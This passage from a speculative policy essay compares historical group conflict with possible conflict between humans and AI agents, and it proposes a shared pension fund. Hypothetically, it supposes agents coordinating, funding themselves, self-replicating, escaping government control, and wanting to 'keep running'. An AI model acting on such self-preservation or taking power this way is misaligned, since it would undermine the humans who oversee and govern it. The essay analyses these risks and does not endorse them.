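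If conflict comes mainly from grievance, the greater danger between humans and agents may come from people who have lost their jobs, since Hall's agents barely reacted to unequal pay. If it comes mainly from opportunity, agents could be more dangerous even without resentment, because they could coordinate quickly, pay for their own operations and copy themselves to replace losses. On paper, agents are already poor and excluded from power, like the groups most at risk in the data, but nobody has shown that agents want land, money or votes for themselves.

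These studies compare unequal groups with more equal ones, so they do not test what happens when a government narrows the gap. Redistribution might calm the poorer group and anger the richer one, although the evidence that rich groups rebel is weak. The strong effect of political exclusion suggests that redistribution alone may not prevent conflict. Irish farmers, for example, supported a revolution after most of them had bought their land.

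### Which protections would carry over

The groups that kept their incomes had different protections, and some of these would be much weaker between humans and agents:

| Protection | Example | Between humans and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | American pensioners | Would work as long as elected governments could enforce their laws against agents |
| Shared membership | Western Germans who paid for the east | Weak, unless agents regard humans as part of their own community |
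| Prospect of needing the same help | Workers who expect to draw a pension | Agents may become obsolete, but they will not become human |
| Output worth taxing | Chinese farmers under the Mongols | Would disappear if people produced almost nothing |
| Power when making the deal | Irish landlords before 1911 | Strong today, and likely to shrink as agents do more of the work |

Voting rights seem the most useful protection for now, because humans already have them and agents do not. But voting did not help Greek pensioners much against foreign lenders, and it would not help people whose government could no longer control the agents it taxed.

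Governments might create some of the missing protection. For example, one pension fund could support both people without wages and agents that can no longer earn their running costs, and the law could require any cut to apply equally to both. A working agent that wanted to keep running would then have a reason to defend the fund, much as a young worker does. Agents would have to pay in before they could draw anything out, so that making copies of agents could not bankrupt the fund. Starting the fund while humans still write the rules would be safest.
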